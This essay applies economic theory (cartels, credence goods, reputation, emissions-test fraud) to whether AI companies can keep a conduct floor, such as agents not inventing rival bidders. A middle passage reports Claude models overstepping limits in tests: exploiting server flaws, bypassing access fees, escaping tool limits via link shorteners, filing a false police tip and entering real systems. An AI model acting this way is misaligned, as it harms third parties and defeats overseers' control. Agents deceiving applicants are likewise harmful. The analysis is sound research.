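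Moody's and Standard & Poor's long had the credit rating market almost to themselves. Then Fitch, a small agency, grew through mergers and new business. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where the two older agencies faced more competition from Fitch with those where they faced less.

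In industries where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher and tracked bond yields less closely. Standard & Poor's ratings, the only ones with default data available, were also worse at predicting default. Companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

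Becker and Milbourn argue that an agency stays honest because its reputation will earn it money later, and that a third competitor reduces those future earnings. As in tacit collusion, anything that lowers the future value of keeping the standard makes a lapse today more tempting. But this isn't quite tacit collusion, since no agency needs to punish another.

Becker and Milbourn checked in several ways whether Fitch had grown fastest where companies were hard to rate. Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't more opaque. Becker and Milbourn also replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based only on its 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found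 no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. The claim that a third competitor weakened the standard is therefore plausible but disputed.

Becker and Milbourn warn against extending their finding to other markets. Other researchers have found that competition improves the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so their mistakes come to light quickly, while a bond may have ten or twenty years to run when an agency first rates it. An AI agent bargaining for a landlord resembles the rating agency on both counts, because the landlord pays and the applicant may never learn that the agent invented the other bidder.

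### Does competition itself wear down ethics?

Shleifer (2004) argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that people often blame greed for conduct that competition forces on firms. For example, a factory that hires children has lower costs and can charge less, so its rivals must also hire children or lose customers, even if their owners object to child labour. In the long run, though, he thought competition could also encourage decent conduct, because it makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for it.

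Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the first half of this. They find that intense competition leaves the ethical standards of profitable suppliers unchanged, as long as those suppliers care about consequences. Intuitively, a firm's gain from cutting a corner is the number of customers it wins times the profit on each. Suppose fiercer competition makes twice as many landlords ready to switch to Alder but halves the profit on each. Alder still gains 3, so if its scruples outweighed that gain before, they still do.

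This depends on margins falling as customers become more willing to switch. If the price can't fall, perhaps because the product is already free, greater willingness to switch only adds to the temptation, and Shleifer's worry applies again. Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards may fall under intense competition. Such a supplier pays for its higher standards out of its profits, so when margins are thin it may have to choose between lowering its standards and closing. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest that these suppliers may need protection. A minimum standard set at the level of the most scrupulous company would therefore be the first to suffer from new competitors, while a modest one might survive.

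Their suppliers care about what happens to people, not about whether they themselves took part in a harm, so the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" has some force for them. Say ten landlords ask Birch for an agent that invents bidders, Birch refuses, and four of them leave for Alder. The refusal has protected six applicants instead of ten. If every landlord would leave, it has protected nobody, and a company that counts only consequences has no reason to refuse. The excuse gets stronger as the number of lax competitors grows, but it depends entirely on their being lax. If Alder and the others also refuse, the four landlords have nowhere to go and Birch's refusal protects all ten applicants.

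## What do rivals have to see?

In every calculation so far, Birch has learned for certain within a year that Alder was lying to flat-hunters. Rivals often know much less. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to a price agreement in an industry that newcomers can't easily enter. A seller keeps its list price and quietly offers one large customer a discount. The other sellers notice only that a customer has gone, and customers also leave for reasons other than a secret discount. Policing a cartel therefore consists largely of finding out what its members really charge.

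Alder's invented bidder is hard for rivals to detect, like a secret discount. Alder can keep promising fair dealing on its website, and the landlord who gains from the lie has no reason to mention it.

Levenstein and Suslow concluded from studies of actual cartels that many survive, though many economists had inferred from Stigler that cartels are fragile. But cartel members can meet and compare their books, which firms that keep a floor without an agreement can't do.

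### What a delay costs

The detection lag is the time between a firm's undercutting and its rivals' response. Call it k years. Alder now earns T in each of the k years before Birch responds and P in every year after that, so undercutting is worth

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the floor is still worth R/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging as before, keeping the floor pays when

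δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the same critical discount factor as before. The only change is that δᵏ has to reach it instead of δ. For lags shorter than a year, k is a fraction.

| Detection lag | Critical discount factor, case A | Critical discount factor, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 years | 0.81 | 0.93 |

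A firm with a discount factor of 0.91 keeps a case B floor if its rivals would catch a breach within about three years, and a case A floor if they would catch it within almost nine. If the firm also expects a 20 per cent yearly chance of a knockout breakthrough and 15 per cent growth, its effective discount factor falls to 0.84, as calculated earlier, and these limits shorten to about 19 months in case B and just under five years in case A.

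The top row shows why the two petrol stations can so easily hold a common price. When a rival can respond within weeks, even a very impatient firm gains little by undercutting.

### Cheating or bad luck?

Birch may also get a signal in time but not know what it means. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, the player would lose at least that many about one time in twelve. The player would lose at least 40 rounds out of 100 about one time in fifty, and at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never. At some point the player concludes that the die is loaded, but a cheat who stops early enough may not be caught.

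Birch could be losing landlords because Alder's agent lies, or because it writes better adverts. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the setting Stigler described, in which rivals' sales are public but their prices are private. AI companies are in a similar position. Anthropic had to publish its revenue to list on the stock market, but revenue figures don't show how an agent talks to strangers.

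Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what firms can do if they can never be certain whether a rival has overproduced. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce without seeing how much the others produce. All of them see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms hold back production until the price drops below a trigger level. Then, whatever caused the drop, they all compete normally for a fixed time before holding back again.

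If the threat of punishment is strong enough, no firm cheats. So when the price falls below the trigger, every firm can work out that weak demand is to blame, but they punish each other anyway. If they let it pass because everyone is probably innocent, a firm could cheat and expect the same leniency.

Firms can try the same scheme with a conduct floor. Suppose Alder and Birch can't see each other's negotiations, but both see how many complaints about letting agents a tenants' charity receives each year. The number is high in one year out of ten if both firms are honest, and in six out of ten if one of them lies. After a high year, both firms stop following the floor for a while and then return to it.

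In case A, with a discount factor of 0.91, a three-year lapse costs each firm about 8.8 units, after allowing for the false alarms that would have come in those years anyway. Lying raises the chance of a lapse by 0.5, and the lapse starts a year later, so the expected cost of lying is 0.91 × 0.5 × 8.8, or about 4.0. This exceeds the temptation of 3, so the floor holds. With a two-year lapse, the expected cost is 2.96, slightly less than the temptation, and the floor fails. But even with a three-year lapse, false alarms occur about once every ten honest years, so the two firms spend roughly three years out of thirteen lying to applicants although neither ever broke the floor.

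In case B, the same firms can't keep the floor at all. Even a permanent lapse costs each of them only 5.5 units, so the expected cost of lying is 2.5. They could have kept the floor if they saw each other clearly, since 0.91 is well above 0.75. The charity's number is of some use, but it is too noisy to support a floor whose collapse costs the industry so little.

### Can information make things worse?

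Rivals who watch each other every day don't necessarily collude better than rivals who look once a year. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) proves that two firms can't collude at all if they sell identical goods, compete on quantity, and can both respond quickly to noisy information that arrives continuously and without sudden events.

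The complaint count shows roughly why. Suppose a year of lying by Alder raises the yearly count by two standard deviations, or twice the size of a typical random swing. Random swings partly cancel out over a year but not within a day, so one day of lying raises that day's count by only about a tenth of a daily standard deviation. If the firms respond to rises that small, they will constantly punish each other for random swings and lose whatever they would have gained from restraint. If they ignore such rises, Alder can lie without being punished. Judging only the yearly total doesn't solve the problem, because Alder can watch the total build up and start lying in a year when it is comfortably low.

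AI companies don't sell identical goods by quantity, so the theorem is only a warning for them. I think the condition about sudden events matters most for conduct. A leaked transcript in which Alder's agent invents a bidder is a sudden event, and an honest firm would hardly ever produce one. A minimum standard is unlikely to hold if rivals enforce it by watching for drift in their market shares, but it may hold if they rely on rare, damning evidence like the transcript.

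Information about rivals can also help a firm cheat. Several recent cartels worked to keep their members' actions and results private. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, showed that this can increase a cartel's profits, because a firm that knows more about its rivals can find a more profitable way to break the agreement. Their conditions apply to cartels that divide up the market, where a firm that knows how business is going in a rival's territory also knows when selling there would be most profitable.

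Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, examined a real bidding ring that decided in advance who would win each auction. When the ring worried about cheating, it kept the winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. Suppose the chosen winner plans to offer to do a job for 97. A loser who knows this can take the job by offering 96.9. A loser who knows only that the offer will be between 90 and 100 has to offer about 90 to be sure of winning, which removes most of the gain from cheating.

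AI companies could run into this problem if they shared records of the requests that their agents refuse. The records would show Alder whether Birch was keeping the floor, but they would also name the landlords who had asked Birch for a phantom bidder, the customers most worth poaching. Records of how agents behaved, without the customers' names, would let rivals check whether the floor was being kept while revealing less about customers.

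### Who can see what an AI company does?

How long Alder could hide a breach depends very much on where the breach takes place.

| Conduct | Who can observe it | How a rival would probably learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Published policies | Anyone | By reading them |
| Refusals by the public product | Anyone with an account | By sending the same requests |
| Conduct inside a private contract | The customer, and each third party in their own case | Through a complaint, a lawsuit or a leak |
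| Versions built for a government | The agency and the company | Through a leak or an official inquiry |
| Unreleased models | The company's staff and any testers it invites | From the company itself, or from a whistle-blower |

Rivals can easily compare a company's published policy with their own, but they can't easily check whether the company follows it. Testing the public product gives better evidence of that, and outsiders already do it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiment, for instance, scored the honesty of models from three companies. But a test shows only how the model behaves under the tester's instructions. Alder's agent might be honest with Birch's engineers but invent bidders when a landlord tells it to get the highest rent it can.

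When the agent works under a private contract, the flat-hunter sees only her own conversation. To catch the lie, she would need to know what the agent told the landlord about other applicants, and even the landlord may never read those messages. With a government version, secrecy rules may stop the few people who know from speaking. Rivals can see neither the capabilities nor the conduct of an unreleased model.

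Anthropic has published some evidence on how long conduct inside a company stays hidden. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October, describes four kinds of action Claude took during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so rivals cannot check the account.

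On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained of a two-month delay, though the dates above are 81 days apart.

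If every breach came to light within 81 days, the formula would require a discount factor of only about 0.3 for a case B floor. But nobody outside Anthropic discovered this breach. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police found it only after Anthropic told them where to look. A company that had broken a floor on purpose would be unlikely to search its own records and publish the result. The 81 days therefore reflect a company that was willing to disclose, and a rival should expect to wait much longer to catch one that isn't.

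Another case took longer to detect even though the company was searching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. A faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed those transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

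It took about seven months to discover the January incident and eight to publish it. It was discovered because an outsider was going to see the records, which supports the case for the audits that AI companies have promised. All of these incidents were accidents in testing, and no company gained customers from them. Still, Alder might take just as long to find out that its own agent had been lying to flat-hunters.

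Anthropic has since stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It has also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. Such a classifier cuts the company's own detection lag to almost nothing, but a rival's lag still depends on what the company chooses to publish.

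### A case outsiders can measure

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated visitors may collect which pages. The file cannot enforce these rules. An AI company that obeys them gives up some material, and the benefit goes to a website owner who may never have bought anything from the company, so obeying them is a small-scale example of a conduct floor. The website's log also records each visit.

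The newest measurement is in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up their own websites and, between mid-September and mid-November, asked AI services questions about the pages. Each page contained a unique code and each address included a tag for the service, so they could match every visit to a question. They studied page fetchers, which open a page when a user asks something, rather than the crawlers that gather text for training. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. The researchers saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher, and none that they could trace to xAI's.

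The researchers work mainly at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and have no obvious stake in the answer. Their experiment shows which fetchers request a site's access rules, and a fetcher that never requests them can hardly be following them. But the test sites allowed every visitor on every page, so the experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a ban.

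Other figures come from TollBit, which counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy. In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page fetchers TollBit identified reached forbidden pages on the European sites it discussed, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

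TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers. The website for its *State of the Bots* (2026) lists products including a paywall for bots and licensed access to publishers' content, both of which are easier to sell if robots.txt doesn't work. This may affect which counts the company highlights, though it is no reason to think they are wrong. TollBit's earlier figures came from its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) and, for late 2025, from a report by Digiday.

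| Period | Measured by | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | TollBit | AI bot requests that bypassed the file | 3.3 per cent |
| Spring 2025 | TollBit | AI bot requests that bypassed the file | 13.3 per cent |
| Late 2025 | TollBit, in Digiday | AI bot scrapes that bypassed the file | 30 per cent |
| First half of 2026 | TollBit, in Search Engine Journal | Page fetchers that reached forbidden pages, European sites | About 15 per cent |
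| Autumn 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Fetchers that request the file | Anthropic's does; OpenAI's and xAI's do not |

The drop from 30 to 15 per cent doesn't show that bots became better behaved, because the first figure is a share of scrapes and the second a share of fetchers in one region. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because, as PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out, a bot can't break a rule that nobody has written for it. Only 9 per cent of European sites forbid Anthropic's fetcher, against 26 per cent in North America.

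*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found in tests that ChatGPT's built-in fetcher requested robots.txt and stayed away if the file forbade it. In December 2025, according to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise that this fetcher would comply from its documentation. OpenAI reasons that the rules for crawlers may not apply because a person asked for the page. Anthropic said in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect the file, but in March Google listed a new agent on terms similar to OpenAI's.

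The change was easy to detect. OpenAI made it in a public document, a consultant spotted it, and any website owner could check the log. The standard slipped anyway, because no rival had an evident way, or much reason, to punish OpenAI. The firms also disagree about whether this is a breach at all. If a fetcher is more like a person's browser than a crawler, OpenAI never agreed to keep it out.

Other operators are harder to see. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary web browser and typically sends six requests per question. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks, and only 38 of 100 sampled requests came from hosting companies. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, found in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers on sites that had barred it, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

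Cloudflare can also punish. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and page fetchers from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network, and that it describes the loss of trusted status on its network as "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare sells this protection, so it too gains when crawlers misbehave. The block works on bots that Cloudflare recognises, so a fetcher that identifies itself is more likely to be blocked than one that poses as a person's browser.

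## Is restraint that buyers cannot see harder to sustain than a price agreement?

If Birch takes years to learn that Alder's agent lies, Alder has little to fear from Birch. Alder's customers could punish it sooner, since they use the agent all the time and can cancel whenever they like, but they would have to notice the lies and mind them.

Economists sort the features of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, such as the fit of a coat, from experience qualities, which show only in use, such as the taste of a wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot check even after using the product. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that economists have used the term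 for two problems. A motorist whose car runs again knows the repair worked, but not whether it was needed. A shopper who wants tuna caught without harming dolphins knows what she wants, but can't tell whether the tin contains it.

A letting agent can have all three kinds of quality. A landlord can compare subscription prices before signing up, finds out within weeks what rent the agent gets, and may never learn how the agent got it. The agent's honesty towards applicants is a credence quality, like the treatment of the dolphins, but the landlord may not care about applicants the way the shopper cares about dolphins.

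### The margin that keeps a seller honest

Suppose for now that landlords do care, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court could help the buyers. They assumed that buyers tell each other everything at no cost, so a seller who cheats one of them loses all of them for good. Even then, if competition has pushed the price down to cost, every seller cheats, because it has no profit to lose when its customers leave. A seller stays honest only if it earns a margin on honest work and losing that margin would outweigh the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people had to trust them with precious metal.

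Let D be the cost a firm saves each year by cheating, which for Alder might be the wages of staff who check the agent's messages. Let m be the firm's yearly margin when it is honest, r the interest rate, and k the number of years before customers find out. Cheating brings in an extra D in each of the first k years and costs the firm m in every year after that. With δ = 1/(1 + r), the saved costs are worth D(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) today, and the lost margins are worth mδᵏ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when the lost margins are worth at least as much as the saved costs, so mδᵏ ≥ D(1 − δᵏ), or

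m ≥ D × ((1 + r)ᵏ − 1).

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reached the same result by another route. If customers find out after one year, the required margin is simply r × D, a year's interest on the saved cost. With longer delays the interest compounds. For D = 2 and r = 0.1, the required margins are:

| Years before customers find out | Lowest margin that keeps the firm honest |
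|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 11.5 |
| Never | No margin is enough |

The last row shows the case of a pure credence quality. If customers never find out whether a firm is honest, it can promise honesty, charge extra for it and save the cost of providing it.

Discovery is rarely so regular. Shapiro also considers features that are hard to detect after purchase, such as safety, where buyers have some chance of learning the truth in each period. The required margin is then r × D divided by that chance. If landlords have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering the lies, they wait ten years on average, but the required margin is 2, well below the 3.2 required when discovery always takes ten years, because Alder might be caught in the first year. If the chance is 1 per cent, the required margin is 20. Occasional leaks or lawsuits can therefore deter lies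 more than their rarity suggests, but the deterrent weakens as they become rarer.

A legal minimum helps firms keep a higher standard. D is the difference in cost between what a firm promises and the worst it can get away with selling. If the law bans the worst conduct and the ban is enforceable, D shrinks, and so does the margin a firm needs to stay above the legal minimum. The drawback Shapiro identifies is that a minimum standard also removes cheap products that some buyers would have been happy with. This is less of a worry when a product is cheap because a flat-hunter bears the harm.

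### Can competition take that margin away?

Firms may let quality slip even when customers punish every lapse. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that competition for customers can eliminate the profit margin that gives firms a reason to maintain quality.

Suppose an honest agent costs 10 a year per landlord to run, a careless one costs 8, and landlords find out which they have after a year. At 10 per cent interest, the price has to be at least 10.2 for a firm to gain nothing by running the careless agent. Alder has 100 landlords at that price and now offers one year at 10.05. Landlords have no reason to distrust the offer, because this year's price doesn't change what Alder would gain or lose by cheating. It would still save 2 per landlord this year and lose 0.2 a year from next year on, which is worth 2 today. The discount costs Alder 0.15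 on each of its 100 customers, or 15 in all. Each new landlord who stays is worth 2.05, made up of 0.05 this year and 2 for later years, so the discount is profitable if it attracts at least eight.

Birch can make the same calculation. But if both firms keep discounting, next year's margin of 0.2 disappears, and neither has a reason to stay honest. Landlords who understand this should not believe either firm.

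Kranton's result holds only if a price cut wins enough customers who stay. If landlords switch to the cheapest offer every year, a discount brings no lasting gain, and the margin can survive. The cut also must not make the firm's customer numbers more erratic, since a firm with unusually many customers one year has more to gain than usual by cheating them. Kranton also assumes that firms don't respond to each other's past prices. If they did, they could keep the margin by tacitly colluding on price.

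An industry association can do the same job openly. Medieval guilds banned tricks that customers couldn't detect. German butchers were forbidden to put worm-eaten meat in sausages, and pewterers to use too much lead, which a buyer would notice only after long use. Guilds made spot inspections and heard complaints, but they also restricted entry and forbade members to work after nightfall. In Kranton's account, these limits on competition mattered as much as the inspections, because they protected the profits that made honesty worthwhile. American physicians' average real income more than doubled in the early twentieth century after the American Medical Association gained control over who could practise, and she writes that the quality of medicine also improved dramatically.

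It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from higher incomes and how much from keeping out quacks. The direct evidence she collects is limited. Among American airlines, lower profits were associated with worse safety, most clearly at small carriers. Advertising by optometrists lowered their prices and the quality of their work. But competition in routine legal services in Britain cut prices and left clients more satisfied.

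Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, gives a reason to expect competition to help. In his model the price is fixed, as it roughly is for insured patients, and buyers get an imperfect impression of each seller's quality. They choose the seller who looks best, or buy from nobody if even the best looks too poor. When more sellers compete, one that skimps on quality is less likely to look best, so it gains less by skimping and buyers can be more trusting. But if impressions are too unreliable, no one buys, no matter how many sellers there are. In this model, competition improves quality only where buyers can at least partly see it. For example, landlords see rents, so more competition among letting agents should produce agents that get better rents.

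Dulleck and colleagues tested credence goods with 936 participants playing buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. The researchers ran 16 versions of the market, with and without each of four features. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Letting them choose among several sellers cut prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied a treatment that was too weak to work. A liability rule that obliged sellers to supply a sufficient treatment mattered most. Buyers in the experiment found out whether the treatment had worked and bore the harm themselves if it hadn't, whereas a flat-hunter facing Alder's agent didn't choose the seller and may never know that anything went wrong.

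Buyers who cannot see whether a seller is cheating can sometimes work out whether it has a reason to. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows that honest markets can exist if customers can infer this from prices and market shares. A rental applicant could reason similarly about letting agents. An agent that takes a percentage of the rent profits directly from inventing a rival bidder, whereas one that charges landlords a flat fee gains only if the landlords stay longer or recommend it.

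### Price and conduct side by side

Both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating are larger in a price agreement between two firms than under a typical conduct floor. The table compares case B, where most of the harm from laxity falls on outsiders, with the textbook price agreement, whose profits are scaled so that each firm earns 10 when both show restraint.

| | Price agreement | Conduct floor, case B |
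|---|---|---|
| Both firms restrained | 10 each | 10 each |
| One undercuts | 20 for it | 13 for it |
| Neither restrained | 0 each | 9 each |
| Temptation | 10 | 3 |
| Yearly loss once restraint ends | 10 | 1 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Highest interest rate at which restraint pays | 100 per cent | 33 per cent |

The critical discount factor depends only on the ratio of the temptation to the yearly loss. A firm that cuts its price gains more than three times as much as one that lowers its standard of conduct, but it then loses ten times as much every year. The floor in case B would be as easy to hold as the price agreement if the temptation fell to 1 or the yearly loss rose to 3.

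The punishment is weak because landlords keep paying. Both petrol stations lose their margins in a price war, but if Alder and Birch both become lax, they keep their customers and prices, with only slightly worse reputations.

They also share that name. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2010), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, studied products such as Washington apples, where buyers learn what to expect of the whole group but can't tell which grower supplied a particular apple. If four equal growers share a reputation and one improves its apples by 4 points, the average rises by 1. That grower pays for the whole improvement but gets a quarter of the benefit, so quality falls as the number of growers rises. A flat-hunter who concludes that "AI agents lie" is judging Alder and Birch as a group, as buyers judge apple growers. McQuade and colleagues found that minimum quality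 standards improve welfare in such markets, and that if buyers know which country a product comes from, a standard in one country raises the profits of its own firms and lowers those of firms elsewhere. AI companies that kept to a minimum standard under a name the public recognised could perhaps gain in the same way.

### Would the customer mind?

The figure of 13 for the undercutter depends on landlords moving to Alder. Landlords can't see the lies Alder's agent tells, so they would move only because of something they can see.

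Some landlords value honesty. A bank that lets out property, for example, might be horrified to learn what its agent had been saying. Alder can't win these customers by lying. It only saves the cost of the checks it stops making, say 0.5 a year, and it risks losing the customers when the truth comes out. By the formula for the honest margin, the threat of losing 0.8 a year after discovery is enough to deter Alder, even if discovery takes ten years. Alder earns 10 a year, so it would stay honest if about a twelfth of its profit came from customers who would leave, even if Birch did nothing in response.

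Now suppose the landlords don't care and their rents don't depend on the lie. Alder again saves 0.5 a year by dropping the checks, and no customers switch firms. The only cost is to the industry's reputation. Suppose each firm that drops the checks costs every firm, itself included, h a year. Alder then gains 0.5 − h by dropping them, whatever Birch does. If h is 0.6, neither firm wants to drop the checks, and the floor needs no enforcement. If h is 0.3, Alder gains 0.2 by dropping them, but if both firms do so, each earns 9.9 instead of 10. The critical discount factor is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If h is 0.2, each earns 10.1 when both drop the checks, so both would prefer to have no floor, as in case C.

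Few people learn of a hidden lie, so h is probably small, and a floor that costs money to keep would then fail. But the sums at stake are small too. When lying won customers, a company had to value honesty at more than 3 units a year to resist undercutting a restrained rival. When the lie is hidden, any value above 0.5 units is enough, even if the rival has already given in. Ordinary scruples, or the trouble of changing a product that works, could keep such a floor in place for years without any threat.

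This changes if Alder passes on the saving as a lower price, because every landlord can see the price. A firm in a market with thin margins may have no other use for the saving.

Finally, some landlords gain from the lie. They don't see the phantom bidder, but they see an extra 100 a month. This wins Alder customers it would not otherwise have had, so the temptation is back at 3. Those customers will not punish Alder for a lie that benefits them.

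| Landlords | What Alder gains by being lax | Who might punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Value honesty | Saved checks | The landlords, once they find out |
| Don't care | Saved checks | Nobody in particular, though the industry's name suffers |
| Gain from the lie | New customers | Rivals, or somebody outside the market |

Whether customers gain from an AI agent's lies depends partly on how the company builds the agent. In the haggling experiments described earlier, ordinary models gained nothing by misleading the other side, which would put their customers in the middle row. A model rewarded in training for its share of the surplus won far more, perhaps partly by deception. A company that rewards its agent for results may move its customers into the bottom row without intending to.

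### When firms hold the price and compete on the rest

Many cartels have agreed on price and competed on everything else. Economists call it semicollusion when firms collude on one thing and compete on others. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) surveys the research and offers a reason why price is so often what firms agree on. A seller can usually see a rival's price and change its own at once, so it can notice a breach and respond quickly. Spending on research or advertising is harder to observe and slower to adjust.

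Changes in an AI agent's conduct, like changes in research, take rivals longer to detect and match than changes in price. If Alder loosens its agent, Birch may need months to find out and more months to retrain its own.

In Steen and Sørgard's examples, firms that agreed on price competed in other ways. Norway's three cement producers had a price cartel from 1927, and each got a share of the home market in proportion to its share of total capacity. By the early 1960s, they had built so much capacity that they saw large benefits in merging. Shipping lines that agreed on freight rates competed on frequency of departures, speed and ship size.

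Holding up the price makes this rivalry fiercer, because each extra customer is worth more. In a simple model in the survey, firms divide the market according to how much they advertise, and each firm's advertising rises in proportion to its margin. Firms can even earn less than they would if they also competed on price. In a model that Fershtman and Gandal published in 1994, two firms build capacity and then sell. If a unit of capacity costs 0.2, each firm earns about 0.071 when they compete at both stages, but 0.0625 when they compete on capacity and collude on price. Collusion gets them the monopoly price, but they spend more than they gain from it on capacity they don't use.

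The same could happen with conduct. Suppose Alder and Birch keep subscription prices high without an agreement, which doubles the profit from each landlord. Alder then gains 6 instead of 3 from the landlords it wins with phantom bidders. If the loss from joint laxity stays at 1, perhaps because it is the cost of complying with a new law, the critical discount factor rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

This seems to contradict Klein and Leffler, who argue that a high margin keeps firms honest, but the margin's effect depends on what customers want. If landlords would leave a company whose agent lies, a high margin discourages lying because the company would lose it. But a high margin gives the company more reason to lie if the lies get results that attract landlords. Guild-style limits on price competition would therefore protect the shopper who wants dolphin-safe tuna but could make things worse for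 the flat-hunter.

Steen and Sørgard also discuss the reverse arrangement, in which firms cooperate on something other than price and keep competing on price. Competition authorities are much more tolerant of this, at least for joint research. A conduct floor is an arrangement of this kind, and firms may welcome one if it ends a contest that was costing all of them money. After the United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970, the tobacco companies' profits appear to have risen, because they no longer had to match each other's commercials. A floor that ruled out phantom bidders would save companies less, because lying costs them little.

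### A market where customers want leniency

Vehicle inspection in New York State has most of these features. Private garages test whether a car's emissions are within the legal limit. The driver pays and wants a pass, the people who breathe the exhaust have no say, and the state sets the price of the test, at about 27 dollars around New York City and 11 dollars elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, so they compete on service, which gives them a reason to pass cars that exceed the limit.

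*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Failing a car made its driver 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, which hurt the garage because garages earn far more from repairs than from tests. Garages could cheat by wiping a car's stored fault codes just before the test, or by connecting the equipment to a cleaner car of the same model.

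About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. That is roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first competitor seemed to have about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

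Garages in busy areas might have high pass rates because they get cleaner cars, or because neighbouring mechanics teach each other tricks. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked cases where competition should make no difference. At 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. The effect also disappeared for cars from 2001 onwards, whose test rules made it much harder to get away with wiping the codes, and for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. New garages responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

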